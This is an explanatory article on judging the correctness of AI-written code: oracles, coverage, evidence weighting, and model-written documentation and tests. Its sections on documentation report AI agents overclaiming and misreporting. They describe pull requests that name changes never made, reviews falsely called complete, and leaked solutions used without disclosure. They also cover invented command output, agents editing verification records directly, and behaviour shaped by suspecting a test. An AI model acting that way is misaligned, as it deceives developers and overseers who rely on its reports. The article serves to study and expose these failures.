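# How to tell whether software written by an AI model is correct: the builder's own evidence and independent testing

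## What counts as evidence that a program is correct?

Software verification means finding out whether a program does what it should. Programmers have argued about how to do this since the 1960s, mostly assuming that a person wrote the program, but language models now write whole programs. A coding agent is a model that can edit files and run commands. Given a description of a task, it writes the code and tests, runs the tests, fixes whatever fails and reports that the work is done. The model in this role is the builder. The developer is the person who directs it and is responsible for the result. A verifier is any person or model that gathers evidence about the program and did not build it.

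When a project has no verifier, the builder supplies both the program and nearly all the evidence that it is correct. Sion and April (2026) examine this situation in *Who Verifies the Builder?* and point out that the worry is older than AI. Testing textbooks advise programmers against testing their own programs, and standards for critical software require some checking by people independent of the development team.

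In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model write an invoicing service for freelancers, which stores documents and takes card payments, and then publishes it. A prospective client asks why anyone should trust it. The developer points to a forty-page README (the document that introduces a program to its users), 600 tests that all pass, six weeks of running a real business on the service, and the transcripts of every session with the model. Nobody else has tested the service, and the client wants to know how strong this evidence is.

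*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a small operating system in which a Claude model wrote every line, including the compiler that builds it. Monperrus published the code, its history and the complete transcript. The transcript records 113 defects that the model found and fixed, but only 59 of them appear in a commit message, the note saved with each change. Someone who read only the code's history would miss nearly half. This was one session with one model, and other sessions may look quite different.

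### Correct relative to what?

A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, a written statement of what it must do. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that takes a year and returns true if it is a leap year. The specification is that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. By this rule, 2024 and 2000 are leap years and 1900 is not, so a function that returns true for 1900 is incorrect.

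Whether the specification is what anybody needs is a separate matter. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how the two relate in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), and the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page, condenses their definitions. A requirement expresses what the customer wants from the project. A domain assumption is a fact about the surroundings that holds whatever the program does. A specification also expresses a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. In Sion and April's notation, with R for the requirement, W for the assumptions about the surroundings, S for the specification and P for the program, a sound development meets two conditions:

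S ∧ W ⊨ R

P ⊨ S

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that whenever the left side holds, the right side does too. The full statement means that a system that meets the specification gives people what they need if its surroundings match the assumptions, and that the program meets the specification.

A lift example in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) shows why both conditions matter. The requirement is that the lift comes to a floor when someone presses the button there. The control program has no direct access to the car. It can set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor, so the specification can mention only those things: set the direction to up, switch on, wait for the floor's sensor, switch off. Meeting the requirement also depends on two assumptions, that the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor and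 that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

If the brakes wear until the car rises 12 inches after the motor stops, the car halts 3.75 inches too high and passengers trip. The program still satisfies its specification and passes every test against it. Testing a program against its specification therefore provides evidence about the second condition, but not the first.

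### What a test can and cannot settle

A test consists of an input and an oracle, which is the means of judging whether the output is right. In the simplest tests, the oracle is an expected value. For example, the leap-year function should return false for the input 1900.

A test needs an expected result to compare with the program's output. For a leap-year program, anyone can look up the rule. For most programs, nobody has a list of right answers, and working them out by hand is slow. Researchers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys decades of partial solutions and concludes that when none of them is adequate, a person who knows roughly what the program should do has to judge the output.

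Language models readily write oracles, which makes the problem easier to overlook. Two expected values can look identical even when one comes from a written rule and the other from a model's guess. Mughal and Bilal therefore ask what one could cite to defend an oracle's verdict. They reviewed 83 studies of oracles in testing pipelines that use language models, and in just over half of them the oracle used no specification. Some oracles treat the code's current behavior as correct, so they can catch later changes but not existing faults.

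An oracle can pass wrong behaviour or fail right behaviour, and Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls these errors misses and false alarms, terms borrowed from decision theory. A test expectation that produces a false alarm is a false oracle. Monperrus describes a miss in which a faulty multiplication instruction made the model's compiled programs compute the wrong positions in arrays. The test for this kept passing because the same wrong formula was used to write the data and read it back, so the errors cancelled. The fault surfaced only when a program read an array that the Linux kernel had written.

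Even with a perfect oracle, a program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers, which allow 2^54 possible pairs. At some tens of microseconds each, testing every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test would therefore cover a negligible fraction of them and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". Faster machines have not solved the problem. At a billion multiplications a second, testing Dijkstra's circuit would take about seven months, but 64-bit numbers are now ordinary, and testing all pairs of those would take around 10^22 years.

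Large programs are harder to get right. Dijkstra noted that if each of a program's N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. For example, a program with 100 parts, each 99% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

The maxim has exceptions. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a function with finitely many inputs can be tested on all of them, and a test does show whether the program is correct on the inputs it tries. Someone could run the leap-year function on every year up to 10,000 in well under a second, but would then need 10,000 right answers to compare with the results. Dijkstra's own remedy, in *The Humble Programmer* (1972), was to construct a proof of correctness alongside the program. Without a proof or an exhaustive test, a passing suite can only make correctness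 more likely.

### Why coverage is a poor answer

Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests, is the figure developers use most often. Low coverage is much more informative than high coverage, because a test cannot catch a fault in a line that never runs.

Suppose the builder wrote the leap-year function as one line that returns true whenever the year divides by 4. A single test, with the input 2024 and the expected value true, runs that line, so coverage is 100%, but the function is wrong for 1900. A test could even call the function with 1900 and not check the result. Coverage would again be 100%, although the function returned the wrong answer during the test. *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating coverage as a measure of reach (which code the tests run) and not of sensitivity (whether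 the tests detect faults).

Averages can also mislead by leaving out test suites that fail to run. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports that test suites by DeepSeek models averaged close to 100% line coverage, counting only the suites that ran. For 75% to 93% of the classes (units of code) under test, the suite did not run.

Coverage is useful in some cases. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports a large replication of earlier work on whether these scores track the detection of real bugs. A mutation score measures how many small deliberate changes to the program make the test suite fail. Coverage gave a meaningful signal for comparing models when the code could reasonably be assumed free of bugs and the tests were there to guard against later changes. Neither score was a reliable indicator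 when the code might already contain the bug. This second case applies to the client of the invoicing service, because nobody has established that the code is sound to begin with.

### Four gaps between intent and running software

Sion and April identify four gaps between what people want and what the software does in use. The document and payment examples below adapt theirs. The password example comes from Easterbrook's *What are requirements?* (2004).

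| Gap | Lies between | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | What people need and the specification | Under the specification, users can read only their own documents. A freelancer's accountant needs to read them too, and nobody wrote that down. |
| Conformance | The specification and the program | Retrying a payment must never charge a client twice. A payment times out, the client tries again, and the program records two payments. |
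| Evaluation | The tests the builder can see and the specification | No user may see another's documents, by any route. The tests try only direct links, the search page leaks documents, and every test passes. |
| Model | The assumed surroundings and the real ones | Passwords keep strangers out of an office. In a care home, residents who cannot remember their passwords share them. |

Checking a program against its specification can close only the conformance gap. The evaluation gap concerns the quality of that check, and Sion and April give it a number. Visible tests are those the builder can run while it works. Held-out tests come from the same specification, but the builder never sees them. Over a set of programming tasks,

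evaluation gap = Pr(program passes the visible tests) − Pr(program passes the held-out tests)

If a builder's programs pass the visible tests on 95 of 100 tasks but the held-out tests on only 70, the visible results overstate the builder's success by 25 percentage points. This estimate depends on the held-out tests being correct, and they can contain false oracles too.

Testing against the specification cannot close the requirement gap or the model gap, because in both cases the specification or its assumptions may be wrong. Sion and April rely on a person to address the requirement gap by approving, in advance, what the verifier must demonstrate, and they rely on evidence from the software in use to address the model gap. Easterbrook similarly says that whether a program satisfies a precise specification is an objective question that a machine could conceivably answer, but that someone still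 has to find out whether the developers understood the relevant needs and facts.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Evidence about a program has value to the extent that it would probably have looked different if the program were faulty. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = Pr(evidence, if the program is correct) ÷ Pr(evidence, if the program is faulty)

The odds that the program is correct after seeing the evidence are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

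Suppose the client at first thinks the invoicing service is as likely to be correct as faulty, which is odds of 1 to 1. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each row starts again from those odds.

| Evidence | Probability if correct | Probability if faulty | Ratio | Chance of correctness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long, polished README | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 50% |
| The builder's own tests pass | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 52% |
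| A verifier's tests pass | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 83% |
| A verifier's tests fail | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0625 | 6% |

On these numbers, the model writes a polished README almost every time, whether or not the code is correct, so the README should not change the client's estimate of whether the program works. A longer README would be better evidence only if faulty programs tended to come with shorter ones. The builder's tests are better evidence, but only slightly, because a builder that keeps working until its tests pass will nearly always finish with passing tests, and if it misread the specification, its tests may contain the same mistake.

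The last two rows show a milder form of Dijkstra's asymmetry. A failure cuts the odds that the program is correct by a factor of 16, while a pass raises them by a factor of less than 5. The table gives a correct program a 5% chance of failing because some of the verifier's tests may have false oracles. If none did, a correct program would never fail, so a single failure would prove the program incorrect.

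The ratio depends on the fault. The developer's six weeks of smooth use would rule out a crash at start-up. But suppose the fault were a double charge after a payment times out, and no payment timed out in those weeks. The program would have run just as smoothly with or without the fault, so the ratio for that fault is 1. Many faults are similarly easy to miss. Of the 113 defects that Monperrus counted, 45 produced no error message, and running without apparent problems is weak evidence that a program is free of faults like those.

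Ratios from separate pieces of evidence multiply only if the pieces are independent of one another, given whether the program is correct. If a program passes the suites of two unrelated verifiers, and each suite carries a ratio of 4.75, the client should move from even odds to about 96%. If the second verifier copied the first one's tests, the second pass was certain after the first, and the client should stay at 83%. Most real pairs fall in between, since verifiers can share a specification, a model or an employer.

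In practice, nobody knows these probabilities exactly. The lower one is usually harder to estimate because doing so requires programs known to be faulty. Researchers often create these by planting faults, called seeded faults, in a working program, and then count how many a test suite catches. If the suite catches 80 of 100, this suggests that a program with one fault has a probability of about 0.20 of passing, provided the seeded faults resemble the ones builders really make.

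## What does documentation written by the model show about the code?

Documentation can mean three kinds of text. An explanation, such as a README or a code comment, tells people how the code works and how to use it. A work report is the builder's account of what it did, such as its final message in a session. An executable document contains commands and the output that a tool recorded when it ran them. The value of each as evidence depends on what in the text would be different if the code were wrong.

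| Kind of text | Example from the invoicing service | What would differ if the code were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Retrying a payment never charges a client twice." | Often nothing, since a model can write this sentence from the request alone. |
| Work report | "I added safe retries, and all tests pass." | The report might mention a problem, if the builder noticed one and disclosed it. |
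| Executable document | A command that retries a payment, followed by the recorded list of charges | The list would show two charges, if the command triggers the fault. |

### Explanations of the code

Suppose the faulty leap-year function, which returns true for every year divisible by 4, has the comment "Handles century years correctly" above it. A correct function could have the same comment. The model probably wrote it from the request, which described what the function should do.

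A model can also write an explanation from the code. An accurate comment on a faulty leap-year function might then be "Returns true if the year divides by 4", and anyone who knows the rule for century years could spot the mistake. A reader who didn't know the rule would learn only what the function does. The text doesn't show whether the model worked from the request or from the code, so a client can't easily tell whether it describes what the program does or what it was meant to do.

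Even an accurate explanation can make a fault sound intentional. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave several of them a small data-analysis program that wrongly counted people with no recorded age as zero years old. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed this and told the user. Claude Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention", though it added that they pulled the averages down. Both models disclosed the facts, but a hurried reader would be more likely to act on Opus 4.8's account.

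### Do descriptions of changes match the changes?

Work reports are easier to check because they make claims about particular work. On GitHub, where much of the world's open-source software is developed, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change with a description and a diff (the list of lines added and removed). A project maintainer decides whether to accept it.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with diffs in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

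score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope component measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code that changed. The file-type component measures whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, changed. The task-type component measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as fixing a bug. The file-type component has the largest weight because it is the most concrete. For example, a description that mentions new tests does not match a diff that contains no test files.

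Scores below 0.61 counted as mismatches. A description that got zero for file types and full marks for the rest would score 0.6 and just fail, while one that got zero only for scope would score 0.7 and pass.

By this measure, 406 of the descriptions, or 1.7%, did not match their diffs. The rate varied about twentyfold between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Mismatched | Accepted, if matched | Accepted, if mismatched |
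|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 59.4% | 3.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 87.2% | 62.5% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 58.3% | 45.5% |
| All | 23,247 | 1.7% | 80.0% | 28.3% |

The Claude Code figure rests on two mismatched pull requests, so it means very little.

Two annotators sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions into eight types. The most common type, at 45.4%, described changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholder or boilerplate text. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to watch for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Such phrases suggest that some descriptions of unmade changes came from jobs that an agent announced but never finished.

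The 1.7% is probably too low, even for mismatches of this kind. Two of the authors labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the formula caught only 54.8% of the ones they judged to be misaligned. They judged 74.2% of the ones it flagged to be misaligned. If both rates held for the whole collection, about 550 pull requests, or 2.4%, would be misaligned. This estimate is rough because the authors picked the 600 to cover the full range of scores rather than at random. They also counted partly aligned descriptions as matches.

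A bigger limitation is that the formula doesn't take into account what the program does. Suppose an agent submits a fix for double charges, with a description of suitable length and changes to both the payment code and its tests. The description can get the top score even if the code still charges clients twice. The study therefore measures how often a description plainly doesn't match the files, and a rate of zero wouldn't show that the descriptions were true.

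Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which had only 8 of its 234 mismatched pull requests accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the study's counts are about 62% and 82%. The association also held when the researchers controlled for the agent, the kind of task and the size of the change. The researchers suggest that bad descriptions undermine trust. This is plausible, but a maintainer would reject an empty pull request even if its description were accurate.

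### Does the builder disclose what it left undone?

A diff shows what an agent changed, but not what it read or checked. If the builder reports that it reviewed every file for security problems, only a record of the session can confirm the claim. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used such records to build a test called OverclaimBench.

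The test consists of five review jobs: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing the configuration of some servers, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. The researchers planted one to four defects in each job. They made sure all the files would fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so that no agent had to skip any for lack of room.

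Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, as they would for a customer. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

The researchers measured coverage from the agent's tool calls and what those calls returned. A file of any length counted as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. The agent could see the line by opening the file, by searching or through a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each final report with the list of files the agent had and had not touched.

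| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Skipped files and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

67.9% of the runs were incomplete, and 80.4% of those had a misleading report that either described the coverage as complete or omitted the gap. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

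These counts limit how much evidence a claim to have reviewed everything can provide. Even if every agent that touched all the files also claimed to have done so, the probability of the claim would be 1 after a complete review and 0.53 after an incomplete one, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. That would raise a reader's confidence that a review was complete from 50% to about 65%. In these runs, a claim was less likely than that to be true, because most reviews were incomplete. Of the claims, 409 were false and at most 366 were true.

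An agent's report that it left work unfinished is much stronger evidence than a claim that it finished, because an agent that had worked on every file would rarely report skipping some. Developers should usually believe the problems an agent reports, but check its claims of success.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The obvious explanation is that they had not read the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had received all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The comparison pools jobs of different difficulty, though, so the difference may not be the same size for any one job. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that the review was partial.

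Using more agents did not make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised coverage, but when a review was still incomplete, the report omitted this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Delegation also means that the final report relies on the subagents' own reports of their work. They note that Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

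OverclaimBench tests reviewing rather than program writing, so its results don't measure how often builders lie about features. A missing feature is easier to notice than a skipped file, which leaves no trace in the finished report. The researchers also made the tasks demanding on purpose, because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming, and they designed them mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus. Still, builders often make the kind of claim the benchmark tests, such as that they checked every place where the program calls a function. Tang and colleagues, cited by Smyth and colleagues, also found inaccurate self-reports in real coding sessions.

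### What the laboratories measure

AI companies release each major model with a system card, a document about the tests they ran beforehand. Anthropic's cards include several measures of false or incomplete reports. These measures count very different things, and their rates range from about 0.2% to 70%.

The lowest figures come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards its successes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes using a classifier to find attempts in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison, and 0.18% of those by Mythos 5.1. Other recent models fell between 0.16% and 0.30%. Anthropic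 designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it will have missed others.

The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes another test, in which Anthropic took transcripts of coding tasks that ended with failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody had approved. It gave each transcript to a model as the model's own work and asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral, while others began by praising the model for doing a great job. Anthropic counted a summary as dishonest if the model didn't volunteer the failure.

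Earlier Claude models failed this test more than half the time. Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8, but it reported failures unprompted much more often than the other Claude models in the comparison. Anthropic cautions that the transcripts are shorter than those of similar failures in real use.

A model that reports its failures honestly may still hide how it reached a solution. Anthropic also sets coding tasks in which the solution is already somewhere in the project, for instance in an earlier change that someone had reversed. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic found a lower rate for Opus 4.8 and a higher one for Opus 5, on a small sample, so this measure shows no steady improvement. Code copied in this way may work well, but a developer who thinks the model solved the problem will overestimate what it can do on the next one.

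Asking for disclosure only partly solves the problem. In a related test on Anthropic's internal systems, Mythos 5 had instructions to report any leaked information it came across. Anthropic found that it still failed to report the leak in about a quarter of the cases where it had seen one.

Anthropic's own figures show an overall trend toward fewer false reports. In its simulated scenarios, Mythos 5.1 also falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models. But a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 35% for Mythos 5.1, that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness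 changes the model's behaviour, so nobody can say how far to adjust the scores, or even in which direction.

Evidence about the newest models is thinner. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, advertises a model that verifies its own work and flags results that don't reproduce. Within days of the model's release in November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported that it cheated far less than earlier models on a set of tasks that tempt agents to cheat. At first peralice took the few flagged runs for grader errors, but then found that the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code, and that the differences affected what the code did. Anyone who read only the descriptions would have been misled. Overall, peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Claude Opus 5.5.

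Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. On OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews were still misleading. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

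The rates of 0.2% in training and 80% on OverclaimBench can both be right because they cover different sets of runs. The training rate is a share of all attempts, including those where the model did everything it reported, while the OverclaimBench rate covers only runs where the agent had left something out. The second kind of rate is more useful for deciding how far to trust a clean report, because it estimates how often a report would look clean when something was wrong.

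### Documents that record real output

Models sometimes make up the results of commands, and the made-up output looks just like real output. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 500 prompts that asked it to run code, read a file or query a database, without providing any tool for doing so. In 13% of cases the model invented the output and gave the impression that it had carried out the request. Anthropic chose prompts that an older model had failed on, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

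The programmer Simon Willison built a small tool, Showboat, to have a program record the output instead of the model. As Willison (2026), in *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, explains, the agent builds up a document by giving Showboat a series of commands. For the leap-year function, it might go like this:

1. `init` creates the document and gives it a title, such as "Leap years".
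2. `note` adds some prose, such as "Century years are leap years only if they divide by 400."
3. `exec` runs a command, such as one that calls the function with 1900, and adds both the command and its output to the document.
4. `image` runs a command that produces a picture, copies the picture and places it in the document. For a website, the picture could be a screenshot of a page. Willison's other tool, Rodney, lets the agent operate a browser to take one.
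5. `verify` runs the commands again and checks that the output has not changed.

If the function is wrong for 1900, `exec` records "true" directly below a note that implies the answer should be "false". A model writing only prose could have left out the mistake without detecting it, but the program's behaviour determines the recorded output.

This works only for the commands that the builder chooses to run. A demonstration with 2024 would record "true" for both the correct function and the faulty one. The builder can also delete its latest entry with the `pop` command, which exists for when something goes wrong, so a demonstration that went badly can be left out of the finished document. Showboat records what the program did but has no oracle, so somebody still has to know what the program should have done.

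Agents can also bypass the recording, because the document is an ordinary text file. Willison has seen them edit it directly instead of using Showboat, which could leave it with output that no command produced.

Running `verify` could expose such an edit if someone other than the builder runs it on a clean copy of the program. However, it would also report harmless differences, such as a date in the output, and miss a wrong answer that comes out the same every time. Willison is "not entirely convinced" by its design. It would be safer to keep the recorded output somewhere the builder cannot write to.

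### What documentation is good for

Documentation is most useful because it gives other people something to test. The sentence "Retrying a payment never charges a client twice" is poor evidence that the invoicing service behaves that way, but a verifier can test it by interrupting a payment, retrying it and counting the charges. Without that sentence, the verifier might not think to run the test, and if the test failed, the developer could reply that nobody had promised to prevent double charges.

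The pull request study gives this argument modest support. It could identify missing changes because the descriptions had named them. An agent that submitted a diff with no description could not have made this kind of false claim, but its reviewers would have had less information to check the diff against.

The argument is weaker when the builder writes the documentation from finished code. If the program charges twice after a timeout, an accurate README might list this as expected behaviour, and a verifier working from that README would write a test that accepts the fault. Mughal and Bilal found the same problem in test oracles that treat the code's current behaviour as correct. A claim is worth testing against only if it comes from what people need, so in practice the developer must have written or approved it before seeing what the code did.

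Documentation may also speed up review, since a reader with a good summary knows where to look, but the evidence is thin. Gong and colleagues found that pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, against 16.0 for the others, and they conclude that each mismatch wastes around 40 hours. But those hours include nights and weekends when nobody was looking at the code, and the mismatched pull requests drew slightly fewer reviews and comments than the others. The study also compared good descriptions with bad ones, not with none, so it can't show how much time a description saves.

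A maintainer who saves time by reading only the parts of the code that the builder's summary mentions will miss any significant change it leaves out. Commit messages can also be incomplete. Those in Monperrus's operating system left out nearly half of the defects that the model had fixed. A false claim that the code has had a complete security review is worse, because it may persuade the developer not to commission a real one.

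The forty-page README is therefore most useful to the invoicing service's prospective client as a source of claims to check. The client could pick out the few that would do the most harm if false, such as those about double charges and who can see whose documents, and ask to see each one tested.

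## What do tests written by the same model show?

The invoicing service comes with 600 passing tests, all written by the builder. A client who ran them would learn that the program produces the results specified in the tests, but it is harder to find out whether those results are right. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, distinguishes a test's prefix, which sets up a situation and calls the code, from its oracle, which contains the expected value. Running a test shows that the prefix works, but it doesn't show that the expected value is right.

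### How code and tests come to share a mistake

Suppose the specification says that an invoice paid more than 30 days after its issue date carries a 5% late fee. The builder writes this function and test:

```python
def late_fee(amount, days):
    if days >= 30:
        return amount * 0.05
    return 0

def test_fee_on_day_30():
    assert late_fee(200, 30) == 10
```

A client who pays on day 30 is on time and owes no fee, so the function is wrong. The test passes anyway:

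1. The model takes "more than 30 days" to mean "30 days or more".
2. It writes `days >= 30` in the function.
3. It sensibly decides to test the boundary and picks day 30.
4. It works out the expected fee from the same reading and gets 10.
5. The function returns 10, the test passes, and the builder reports success.

If someone later corrects the function, it will return 0 for day 30 and the test will fail.

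The builder's tests can still catch slips. If the model had typed 0.5 instead of 0.05, the function would have returned 100 and the test would have failed. But the tests can miss a fault when the expected value has the same origin as the fault. The model may misread the specification every time, even if it has never seen the code. Or it may be able to read the specification correctly but copy the expected value from the faulty code. Writing the tests in a fresh session, without the code, prevents the copying but not the misreading.

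### Testing with and without the code in view

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much difference the code makes. They used three collections of Python exercises (HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench) with about 2,300 tasks in total. Five models wrote ten solutions to each task: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

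The researchers ran every solution on the exercise's reference tests and kept the ones that gave wrong answers. They dropped solutions that crashed and those that failed more than half of the reference tests. If several faulty solutions to a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

The researchers then asked for tests in two ways. In one, the conversation already contained the task and the faulty program, presented as the model's own earlier reply. In the other, a fresh conversation contained only the task description. They counted a fault as detected if at least one test in the suite failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

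Test suites written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while suites written without it detected 25%. All five models detected more of the faults without the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Both kinds of suite ran more than 95% of the program's lines, so measuring coverage would not have revealed the difference.

In a related comparison, the models wrote tests from the faulty code, with or without the task description. Adding the description improved detection by only 1.9 points, which suggests that the models mostly relied on the code once they had it. Asking them to reason step by step, or to question and correct their own tests, did not offset the effect of seeing the code. With the self-questioning prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still detected fewer faults than from the description alone.

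Wrong expected values seem to be the main reason for the misses. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,066 hard faults from the same five models. The generated tests triggered a wrong answer for roughly a third of these faults, but flagged it as wrong for only 1% to 2% of the faults. The researchers then hid the code and had a model write new expected values for the same inputs from the task description. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, so most of the faults still went undetected.

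These experiments used short exercises, and none of the five models is among the strongest of 2026. Better models may well misread fewer specifications, but if they wrote their tests after the code in the same session, any faulty code would still be in their context.

### How far a pass should move the odds

Suppose a correct program always passes its tests, and a faulty one passes unless the tests detect its fault. At the detection rates Konstantinou and colleagues found, a correct program is about 1.16 times as likely to pass as a faulty one (a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.86) if the tests were written after the code, and about 1.33 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.75) if they were written without it.

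If a client initially sees a 50% chance that the program has a fault, a pass should therefore lower that estimate only to about 46% when the model saw the code while writing the tests, and to about 43% when it didn't. Hiding the code nearly doubles the detection rate, but both suites miss most of these faults, so a pass is still weak evidence that the program is correct.

However, Hamidi and colleagues selected faults that were hard to catch. They started with 73,785 faulty programs, some written from deliberately defective task descriptions, and discarded 43,272 because at least a quarter of the available tests could expose the fault. A passing suite would be much stronger evidence that a program has none of these easier faults.

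The easy faults are also the ones a builder has most likely fixed already, since it usually keeps working until its tests pass. This improves the program, but the remaining faults are disproportionately those its tests can't detect. Passing the tests at the end is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than the suite's detection rate on all faults would suggest.

### Tests that lock a fault in

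The late-fee test is worse than no test, because it will fail when somebody fixes the program. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call such a test fault-enforcing, and they measured how often a model writes one in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They took 145 pull requests from three widely used Python libraries (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults in or near the functions each request changed.

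The researchers kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could catch when it had the correct code for comparison. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the change, the faulty code and the differences between them, and it wrote a test for the changed lines. They ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version, so each test falls into one of four classes.

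| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. The test passed, though a reader who knew the library would probably find it odd.

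Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by between 3.5 and 6.5 to 1. Much of this imbalance arose because the model, as in many test-generation tools, revised each test for up to six rounds until it passed on the code it had been given. If that code is faulty, a test that passes on it can only be weak or fault-enforcing. A fault-revealing test fails, so the model rewrites it. An ordinary tool discards any test that still fails after the last round, but the researchers kept these tests to count them.

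A suite that keeps only passing tests will pass whether the program is correct or faulty, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The experiment therefore can't show how many faults the model's tests would have revealed if failing tests had been treated as possible evidence of a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that tools report failing tests instead of repairing or discarding them.

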